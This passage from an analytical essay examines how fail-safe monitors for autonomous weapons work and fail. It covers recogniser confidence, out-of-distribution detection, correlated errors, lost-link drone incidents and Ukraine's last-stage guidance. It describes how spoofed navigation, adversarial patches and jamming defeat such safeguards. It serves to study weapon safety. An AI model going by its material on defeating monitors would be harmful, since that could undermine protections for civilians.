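A monitor can check an aircraft's height against a minimum because it has an altimeter that works independently of the AI pilot and a physical model of how much height the aircraft can lose in half a second. No comparable inequality exists for "this vehicle is a military target". A recogniser can change its label from "bus" to "armoured vehicle" between one camera frame and the next, without any gradual change that a monitor could detect beforehand.

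A designer could write a rule such as "attack only if the recogniser's confidence is at least 95%". This is an inequality, but the confidence figure comes from the component the monitor is supposed to check. It is like replacing the altimeter with the AI pilot's own estimate of its height. If the recogniser classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle with 97% confidence, the monitor allows the attack. Researchers have built separate monitors for recognition errors, but these check for statistical warning signs and cannot offer the kind of guarantee described above.

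Rules about things that sensors can measure independently, such as length, speed or heat, work better. A minimum length could stop a weapon from attacking a motorcycle that it had labelled as a tank, but it would not protect a bus. Patriot used criteria of this kind to identify anti-radiation missiles, and the RAF Tornado met them. Such rules also cannot distinguish a lorry full of soldiers from one full of refugees.

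### When the measurements are false

Even a limit on position depends on sensors. Engineers can allow for ordinary errors by assuming a maximum error and moving the boundary in by that amount, such as ten metres for a satellite receiver accurate to within ten metres. But an enemy who transmits false satellite signals can cause a larger error. If the signals shift the weapon's apparent position by two kilometres, they shift the enforced boundary by the same distance, and the weapon can cross the real boundary without the monitor registering a violation.

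In the pull-up example, an altimeter that reads 100 metres too high would cause a crash even if the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. The backup takes over at an indicated 225 metres, when the aircraft is really at 125. After half a second's delay, the aircraft has 75 metres left for a pull-up that needs 125. It hits the ground while still descending at about 63 metres a second.

Designers can compare several sensors and check whether the readings are plausible, but they then have to decide what happens when the readings disagree. Auto GCAS does not take over if a system it relies on has failed, which is reasonable when an alert pilot is flying. An uncrewed weapon could instead withhold fire, which it can do without knowing its position, but the enemy could then disarm it by jamming. The shot counter and a clock inside the weapon need no outside signal, so false radio signals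 cannot change them.

### A smaller area and a shorter time

A supporter of these limits can concede that no monitor can verify a target and reply that place and time matter more. If a recogniser examines *n* civilian vehicles during a mission and mistakes each one for a target with probability *e*, then

expected wrong attacks = *n* × *e*

as long as the weapon does not run out of munitions. Suppose *e* is 1%. A drone that searches a whole district for a day and sees 200 civilian vehicles will attack two of them on average. If a monitor confines it to one stretch of road for an hour, and it sees ten, the average falls to 0.1. The risk is 95% lower with the same recogniser. Engineers can also be much more confident that the drone will stay in its area than that *e* really is 1%, at least if nobody is falsifying its position.

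The reply is good, and the Patriot case supports it. If the software had blocked every shot into a reserved corridor, and the Tornado had been flying in it, the crew would have survived no matter how the computer classified the aircraft. But the same rule would have stopped the battery from firing at an enemy missile in that corridor.

How much the limits help depends on where a commander sets them. On an empty stretch of desert, *n* may be zero. In a town where soldiers and civilians use the same streets, even a small area and a short time can include hundreds of civilian vehicles. Traffic also changes after launch, and the monitor will keep enforcing the same boundary even if a column of refugees crosses it.

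## Whether target-recognition software can tell when it is wrong

A boundary limits how many civilian vehicles a drone meets, but it does not change how often the drone mistakes one for a target. To catch those mistakes, a fail-safe must detect errors that occur while every sensor and chip is working. Carmakers have the same problem. Their main standard for electronics, ISO 26262, deals with components that malfunction. As Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard does not account for a component that works as built but misreads the road.

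Engineers look for three main signs of error: the recogniser's confidence is low, the object looks unlike anything in the training images, or several recognisers disagree. Any of these can trigger the same fallback, which for most attack drones is to hold fire.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Machine learning often identifies objects correctly 90% of the time, Nagy and Miller write in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), a paper on certifying US Navy weapons. They say this may be good enough for recommending shoes, but not for distinguishing a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. A high success rate is even less reassuring when targets are rare.

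Suppose a drone's camera picks up 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks. Its recognition software flags 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. On average it flags 9.5 tanks and 19.8 other objects, so if the drone attacks everything flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks are wrong, even though the software classified 98% of the objects correctly. The false alarms outnumber the tanks because there are 99 other objects for every tank.

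Now add a gate, a check that can block an attack after the recogniser has flagged a target. If *F* is the number of false alarms, *T* the number of correct detections, *c* the share of false alarms the gate blocks (its coverage) and *k* the share of correct detections it blocks by mistake, then

share of attacks that are wrong = *F*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*F*(1 − *c*) + *T*(1 − *k*)]

In testing, the gate blocks 80% of false alarms and 20% of correct detections. Then the weather or the enemy's behaviour changes, and it blocks only 20% of each:

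| | Tanks attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Gate, conditions as tested | 7.6 | 4.0 | 34% |
| Gate, changed conditions | 7.6 | 15.8 | 68% |

In the changed conditions, the gate does no better than cancelling one attack in five at random. The drone hits four fewer wrong objects than it would without the gate, but only because it attacks less often. Its operators may not notice the change, because the only coverage figure they have is the 80% from the test range.

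### Confidence and abstention

The simplest gate uses a number that the recogniser already produces. The last layer of a typical neural network gives each class a raw score, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the scores are 5 for "tank", 2 for "bus" and 1 for "lorry", the confidence in "tank" is

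*e*⁵ ÷ (*e*⁵ + *e*² + *e*¹) = 148.4 ÷ 158.5 = 94%

A designer can set a threshold below which the system gives no answer. This is *abstention*, and it involves a trade-off between two quantities:

- share decided = objects classified ÷ all objects
- error rate = wrong classifications ÷ objects classified

(Researchers often call the share decided "coverage", but it is different from the coverage of a safety mechanism.) With invented figures for 1,000 objects, the trade-off might look like this:

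| Confidence threshold | Objects classified | Wrong | Share decided | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

Cutting the error rate from 8% to 1% means the software must abstain from half its decisions. That is reasonable if somebody else can take the difficult cases, as when a hospital's software passes a doubtful scan to a doctor. Nagy and Miller similarly recommend adding human involvement to any weapon function that depends on learned software, because they consider it impractical to check such software line by line. A drone that is out of contact can't refer a decision to anyone, so if it abstains, it lets the target go.

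Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence, and often they don't. Softmax percentages always add up to 100% across the classes the developers chose. If the camera is pointed at a combine harvester and the only classes are "tank", "bus" and "lorry", the recogniser must still split the full 100% among them, and most of it may go to "tank". Mohseni and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when conditions change or somebody tries to deceive them. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey from the University of Southampton, gives an example from the board game Go. In the one game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo lost to a world champion, it rated its chance of winning very high until a pivotal move changed the game.

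Some methods let engineers choose a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the error rate below a set limit. The guarantee depends on the images the software processes in use resembling those the engineers used to set the threshold, which an army can't ensure in a war.

Other methods estimate uncertainty more directly. One runs the same image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Mohseni and colleagues cite a version for a self-driving car that needed 128 runs per estimate. A small drone closing on a target may not have the time or computing power for that.

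### Unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the software was trained on. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers use the term in two ways. Some mean only objects of a new class, while others also include familiar objects in a new style or setting. If a tank recogniser was trained without images of combine harvesters or of tanks in snow, a harvester is out of distribution in both senses, but a tank in snow is so only in the second. A gate should block an attack on the harvester, but the commander may well want it to allow an attack on the tank.

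Many detectors work by measuring distance. The network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists. The detector compares a new image's list with those of the training images and flags the image if even the nearest lists are too far away. Engineers can set the distance limit so that the detector flags, say, 1% of familiar images.

Target-recognition software can correctly identify images that differ from those it was trained on. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a distance detector, which flags such images as outliers, on software that identifies objects in radar images. For one version of the software, the detector flagged between 66% and 75% of a set of 1,345 images, depending on its settings. Yet the classifiers did very well on that set on average. A weapon that held fire whenever the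 detector flagged an image would therefore have held fire on most of the targets it could identify. The opposite error is worse for civilians, because the detector will not flag a bus that closely resembles the tanks in the training images.

Researchers usually test whether recognition software can detect unfamiliar objects by leaving some types of object out of its training. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) trains software on radar images of two of three ship types, then tests whether its uncertainty scores pick out the third. Each type is left out in turn. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar object scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but the test covers only three ship types, and a weapon may encounter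 objects that no tester anticipated.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method could solve the general problem of detecting unfamiliar objects. They call detection *learnable* for a family of situations if one method approaches the best possible detector in every situation in the family as the number of training examples grows. The training examples include only familiar objects, but in use an unknown fraction α of the objects are unfamiliar.

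They show that detection is learnable only if this holds for every α:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar objects + α × lowest error on unfamiliar objects

A single detector must do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar objects, which it can't do when the two look alike. Suppose that a detector has been trained on tanks but not on farm vehicles, and that some farm vehicles look identical to tanks from the air when both are under tarpaulins. If the detector treats that shape as familiar, it is wrong about those farm vehicles, and if it treats the shape as unfamiliar, it is wrong about the tanks. The better choice depends on how many of those farm vehicles are in the area, which the detector can't learn from pictures of tanks, however many are collected.

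Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of neural network, detection is learnable in the no-overlap case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that the result gives little practical assurance. More usefully, they show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They also advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and Liu again stress that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice.

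Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detectors of unfamiliar inputs work reasonably well on standard tests, which was hard to explain with earlier theory. They prove that detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance apart. A method will then eventually succeed, but no fixed number of training examples is enough for every situation unless the familiar inputs also stay within a limited range. This matters to whoever certifies a weapon, because they need to know when to stop collecting data.

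A warship and a fishing boat may differ enough for these results to apply, but an enemy who builds decoys or disguises tanks as civilian lorries is deliberately making targets and non-targets look more alike.

### Several models that vote

Another way to catch errors is to run several recognisers and attack only if most of them agree. If three recognisers each have the error rates in the tank example and fail independently, the chance that at least two wrongly flag the same object is

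3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

That is far below the 2% for one recogniser. The benefit shrinks quickly if the recognisers make the same mistakes:

| Errors of the three recognisers | Tanks attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 9.9 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Half shared by all three | 9.7 | 10.2 | 51% |
| All shared | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

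*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signaled the launch of an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

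Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, even though an error in any of 241 intermediate or final results counted as a failure. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. A version from the University of California failed in all 323 cases where one from the University of Virginia failed, though by chance the two would probably not have failed together even once.

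The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying from one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson defend their use of students writing short programs by pointing out that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others, and that engineers would normally duplicate only small, critical pieces of software. They conclude that voting may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence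 at the level of reliability that life-critical systems need. The question is topical again because language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, as Shape of Code notes in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Learned models also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was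 often outvoted.

People's errors seem to overlap much less than software's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This supports Scharre's claim that people are less likely than software to all make the same mistake at the same time.

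These were language models answering questions in text, and image recognisers may overlap less, but their shared training data is a reason to doubt it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of image detectors for military use. Seven had been trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, MS COCO. A designer who picked three of those seven for a vote would get three different architectures trained on much the same data.

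### Tests in bad weather, under camouflage and against deception

Liezenga and colleagues, who work for European defence companies and research institutes, tested whether detectors trained on civilian images would work on military ones. Their test set has 3,316 video frames from France and Norway showing tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people, some in snow or rain or partly hidden by trees. They scored the detectors by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them.

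Every detector scored below 10 on small objects seen from the air. The best overall score, on a more lenient version of the measure, was 29.3. The task was also easier than a weapon's task would be, because the detectors only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", not distinguish a tank from a car. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9.

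A purpose-built weapon would do better than these scores suggest, because none of the detectors had trained on military images and some lost points for leaving the gun barrel out of the box they drew round a tank. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data, which is scarce.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Using an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss, without hurting performance on uncamouflaged vehicles.

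The improvement depended on the type of camouflage. For vehicles covered in branches and leaves, the score rose from 54.1 to 74.2. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military material that the image editor reproduced poorly, it fell from 75.4 to 70.9, then recovered to 76.5 after the researchers showed the editor 14 examples of the material. Developers can therefore prepare a recogniser for a known disguise with only a few examples, but they have no examples of a disguise that the enemy has not yet used. Most of the photographs were also close-ups taken from the ground, so recognising vehicles from a drone would be harder.

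Deliberate deception goes further than camouflage because the deceiver designs a pattern to exploit the software. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) showed that printed patterns could lower an aerial detector's confidence that a vehicle was there, both in simulation and outdoors. However, they tested only one older detector and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. A gate cannot correct a missed vehicle, because it checks only objects that the recogniser has flagged. Missing a tank is fairly safe for bystanders, who are in more danger from a decoy that draws fire or a recogniser that flags a civilian vehicle.

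Defences against adversarial patterns exist, but success against a fixed set of patterns is weak evidence that a defence will work against an enemy who adapts. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to train aerial detectors against such patterns when images are scarce, therefore tests defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Armies should test their gates in the same way.

Accuracy can also decline when nobody is trying to deceive the software. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper that calls for regulation, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that conditions in a conflict gradually diverge from the data its weapons were trained on, for instance when soldiers change uniforms. They offer no measurements, but the camouflage test shows how large the effect of a changed appearance can be.

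### What graceful degradation means for a recogniser

In a machine with spare parts, graceful degradation describes what happens as parts fail, but a recogniser's performance can degrade without any part failing. Dymond therefore defines graceful degradation in terms of the input, with the aim of limiting the loss of performance as images move further from the training data. Dymond is less concerned with the errors themselves than with how they occur, because an overconfident error gives no warning.

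Consider two recognisers in thickening fog, with invented figures:

| | Accuracy of both | Average confidence of A | Average confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Haze | 80% | 81% | 93% |
| Dense fog | 55% | 57% | 90% |

Both lose the same accuracy, but only A's confidence falls with it, so only A would abstain more often as the fog thickened. *Expected calibration error* is a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, engineers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps. Dymond also describes the *E99 error*, which is the error rate among predictions made with at least 99% confidence. It is especially relevant to weapons because these predictions would pass a strict threshold.

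Engineers can measure how a detector's performance declines by worsening the conditions in steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test of drone detectors at ten levels of fog, recording how far the score falls at each level and how well the detector does on small, medium and large objects. A test like this can show whether performance declines steadily or collapses at some point, but only under the conditions that the testers thought to vary.

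Dymond divides responses to unfamiliar data into passive ones, where the model needs no outside help, and active ones, where it takes in new information or retrains. Abstaining and giving a less specific answer are both passive. In Dymond's example of the latter, a disaster-relief drone recognises that land is flooded but not what kind of land is under the water. A weapon might similarly report "tracked vehicle" when it cannot identify the vehicle as a tank. This is useful to an operator, but a tracked vehicle might be a bulldozer, so a drone on its own would still have to hold fire.

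Retraining could adapt a recogniser to snow or new camouflage. But if the software retrains after the weapon is activated, the weapon becomes the kind of changing system that the ICRC warns about, and the test results no longer describe the software in use. It is safer to collect images during missions, retrain at base and test the new version before using it on a mission. Until then, enemy decoys can still fool the old version.

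### A thousand drones with the same software

Drones of the same model normally carry identical copies of the recognition software, so every copy makes the same error when given the same image. The drones see different scenes, and on most days their errors will be scattered. But many drones can make errors at the same time when something changes many of those scenes at once, such as the first snow of winter, a new type of bus or a mass-produced enemy decoy.

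Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, about ten drones make a mistake each day, and a day with more than 25 mistakes would be extremely rare. If instead all the errors come from one shared condition that misleads every drone on one day in 100, there are no mistakes on 99 days and 1,000 on the other. The average is still ten a day, so both fleets are 99% reliable. But the second fleet has about a 40% chance of getting through its first 90 days without a mistake, and its commander might then think it far safer than it is.

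A software fault shared by every drone is a *common-cause failure*, like the corrosion that disabled many W47 warheads. The corrosion took years, but a software fault can reach every drone in the next update. Nagy and Miller describe a ship whose crew downloads new training data for its weapons over an unreliable connection. The file arrives damaged, the check that should detect the damage fails, and the crew believes the update has worked. An enemy can also cause a common-cause failure deliberately, by capturing one drone and finding a weakness in its software that all the others share.

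A gate that is part of the same software can't reliably prevent this, because every copy of the gate will miss the same errors. Using different recognisers across the fleet would help to the extent that their errors differ, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that the benefit would be smaller than it looks. Launching in batches is more dependable. If the army sends 50 single-use drones and finds out what they hit before sending more, a shared fault can cause at most 50 wrong attacks. This slows the attack, and it works only if somebody can see the results, which the Patriot crews in 2003 often could not.

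### Reasons for optimism

Engineers can improve calibration with little computation. One method, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax formula. With a constant of 2, the scores of 5, 2 and 1 in the earlier example become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "tank" drops from 94% to 74%. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on test images. This adjustment makes a confidence threshold much more meaningful in familiar conditions, but the same constant may be wrong in fog.

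Using different kinds of sensor is more promising than adding models that process the same image. Fog that obscures a camera's view may barely affect a radar, and a printed pattern that fools a camera should not fool a heat sensor. If a second sensor had the same error rates as the recogniser in the tank example, failed independently and had to agree before each attack, the drone would attack 9.0 tanks and only 0.4 other objects. About 4% of its attacks would then be wrong, down from 68%. Real sensors will not fail fully independently, because a bus and a tank are both large, metallic and warm, so the second sensor has to measure something that differs between them.

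Narrow target classes also help. A weapon that attacks only large warships on the open sea will meet few objects that resemble them, which is close to the condition under which Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can work. But changing surroundings can still cause problems when the class is narrow. *SULAND v2* (2026) covers software that looks for just two types of landmine lying on the ground, and lists soil, vegetation, shadows, season and camera angle among the things that can disrupt the software.

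The mix of objects can matter more than any of these improvements. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were tanks instead of 10, the original recogniser would find 475 of them and wrongly flag 10 other objects, so only 2% of its attacks would be wrong even without a gate. Armies can sometimes arrange such a mix by using the weapon only against armoured formations far from civilians and keeping it there with geometric limits that a monitor can enforce. They still need a reliable source other than the recogniser for information about what is in the area.

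## Drones that lose their radio link

When a drone's software cannot identify an object, it is usually best to consult the operator watching through the drone's camera. This requires a working radio link, but in Ukraine both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose the link before they reach a target. Engineers call this *lost link*, and they have to decide beforehand what the drone will do when it happens.

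The failure is easy to detect. The ground station sends the drone regular messages, and the drone's computer starts a timer when they stop. Choosing the timer's length takes judgement. At 50 metres a second, a drone with a ten-second timer flies 500 metres with nobody in control. A half-second timer cuts that to 25 metres, but it also reacts to brief interruptions, such as when a ridge blocks the signal.

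People disagree much more about what the drone should do when the timer runs out. An aviation authority wants it to fly home, and an intelligence service wants it to be useless to whoever finds it. An army in battle may want it to hit the target anyway.

### Flying home

Most large military drones have a lost-link routine, a stored flight plan that takes over when contact ends. Typically the aircraft flies to a set point, circles there in case the link comes back, then returns to base and lands. This routine is a good fail-safe over friendly territory.

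On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight (FlightGlobal, 2010). It should have returned to the airfield at once and landed, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, but its lost-link routine failed and it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way, into restricted airspace near Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the helicopter about 40 miles from the capital. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station.

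The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the helicopter to depart from its programmed procedure. It restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed to the error.

The Navy also pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but ordinary flying does not test a routine that runs only when the link fails. If the routine had gone wrong once in those hours, its coverage would be 95% if the link had failed 20 times, but only 50% if the link had failed twice.

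On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which knocked out the drone's engine with a missile. The controller then regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) gives these details, relying on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents. The Air Force's original statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, mentioned only "proactive measures" by a manned aircraft and said there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

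The F-15E was a backup separate from the drone, so the fault that kept the Reaper from turning back could not also disable the fighter. If a fighter is within reach, an air force can send it after one expensive drone, but it cannot do this for hundreds of small drones a day.

Two Predators, an older type of drone, disappeared. The first lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, in May 2009. It did not fly back to its base, and searchers had not found a crash site when the Air Force published *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The second disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East and Central Asia region. Investigators attributed that loss to a failed satellite link that the crew could not re-establish "for unknown reasons", according to Aviation Today (2019).

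All four cases are on record because something went wrong. A drone that loses contact, turns round and lands attracts no attention, so the cases cannot show how often the routine works. They do show that it can fail without known enemy interference.

### Keeping a lost drone out of enemy hands

A gentle landing in enemy territory protects people on the ground but may give the enemy an intact aircraft. A fail-secure drone would instead become useless to anyone who found it.

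In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, in largely good condition. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically. An Iranian engineer told a journalist that they had jammed its link and then sent false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said it had malfunctioned. Many specialists doubted the Iranian story, partly because military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to fake. The cause is still disputed, but no protective measure on board kept Iran from recovering an aircraft that it could study and, by its own account, copy.

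In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotniks, a large stealthy attack drone then in development, over eastern Ukraine. The usual explanation is that the drone's controllers had lost contact with it and the fighter's pilot fired to stop it flying deeper into Ukrainian-held territory, although Moscow has not confirmed this. The wreckage still landed on the Ukrainian side of the front, where specialists examined it.

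Having a drone destroy itself as soon as its link fails would be very expensive, because it would also destroy aircraft that would have come home. The Predator lost in May 2009 was worth about $3.9 million. If a fleet of Predators lost contact 50 times a year and 49 of the aircraft would have returned, immediate self-destruction would waste those 49, worth about $190 million, to keep one out of enemy hands. An explosive charge on board also endangers the ground crew. A more selective rule might destroy the drone only over enemy territory, but the drone would then have to determine its position.

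Encryption makes a lost drone's software harder for an enemy to copy, without harming the drone if it comes back. Ukrainian companies encrypt the AI software on their drones for this reason, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce.

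### Turning the fallback against its owner

In peacetime, a lost link is a random fault. In war, an enemy can cause one whenever a drone comes within range of a jammer. If the drone always turns back when it loses contact, the enemy does not need to shoot it down. Write *j* for the share of drones that lose their link before the final approach, and *h* for the share of the others that hit. Then

share of drones that hit = (1 − *j*) × *h*

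If *h*, the hit rate among drones that interference doesn't stop, is 80% and interference stops one drone in 20, then 76% of all the drones hit their targets. If a jammer stops four in five, only 16% do, even though the drones and the fallback are as reliable as before.

An enemy can also anticipate each fallback. A drone that circles stays near a predictable point, and the enemy can recover one that lands. A drone that flies home may lead observers to the people who launched it.

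False position signals are harder to detect than jamming, because a jammed receiver usually registers that it has no signal, while one receiving false signals reports a position that looks normal. The drone may then carry out its return routine correctly and arrive at the wrong place, as the Iranian engineer described. An enemy can also attack the radio link and satellite navigation at the same time. A return routine that depends on satellite navigation is then a poor backup, because the drone loses both the link and its means of responding to that loss.

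Drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. Outlook India (2026) rightly separates this kind of navigation from weapons choosing their own targets, though people often treat the first as a step towards the second. A drone can find its way without outside signals and still need an operator to approve the target. The same camera and software could also bring it home or steer it into an empty field.

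### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have mostly chosen to let small attack drones continue their attack after losing the radio link. The usual method is last-stage guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks that part of the picture and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the software keeps tracking the same object until impact. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes this as routine on both sides.

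A drone used in this way is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person has selected the target. It is a good example of graceful degradation, because when the link is lost the operator can no longer intervene but the drone can still reach its target.

The method has spread quickly. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, September 2025) reported that AI-guided drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Trench Art dates the method's large-scale use to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

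The number of successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold from the start of 2026 to September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry did not give the starting number. It said Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and a human still made the decision to strike. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

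*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 of the American-made Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but this capability does not show how often a person had already picked the target.

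### How well it works

The ministry's September test gives some idea of how well the software works. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts.

This standard was lenient, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. But if all seven systems had been that poor, the chance of at least six passing would have been about 6%, so most of them are probably better. The scenario, as the ministry describes it, has one vehicle and no civilian traffic or decoys. The test therefore showed whether the software could reach a target, but not whether it could tell the right vehicle from the wrong one.

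Estimates of how much autonomous navigation helps in combat vary. CSIS reported that it raised the success rate from 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures are consistent. If attempts are independent, an army needs five to ten drones on average for each hit at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. However, CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers who sell the technology. It also reported that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

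A former member of a drone unit published his own count in War on the Rocks. In his unit, 43% of sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30% counting missions the unit declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. A 75% hit rate is about 1.7 times as high as 43% but five times as high as 15%, so much of the apparent benefit depends on which ordinary drones the comparison uses and how bad the jamming was.

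The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, similarly claims that its TFL-1 guidance module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1 guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and that all of the first ten test launches hit. By the rule of thumb used for warhead accidents, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 30% (3 ÷ 10).

The farther from the target the software locks on, the longer the operator is out of the loop. At 25 metres a second, a drone takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and a maximum of two kilometres in good conditions, distances the drone would cover in 40 and 80 seconds. In that time a bus can pull up beside an armoured vehicle, and the software can follow the vehicle's shape without checking who has arrived. If jamming has cut the link,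 the operator cannot steer away as the F-15E crew over Serbia did.

This kind of guidance is easier to justify against drones in the air, because they carry no crew and few bystanders are likely to be near them. Falling wreckage can still hit people on the ground. Outlook India reports that Ukraine has interceptor drones that pursue incoming attack drones after an operator has selected the target and given the command.

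### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

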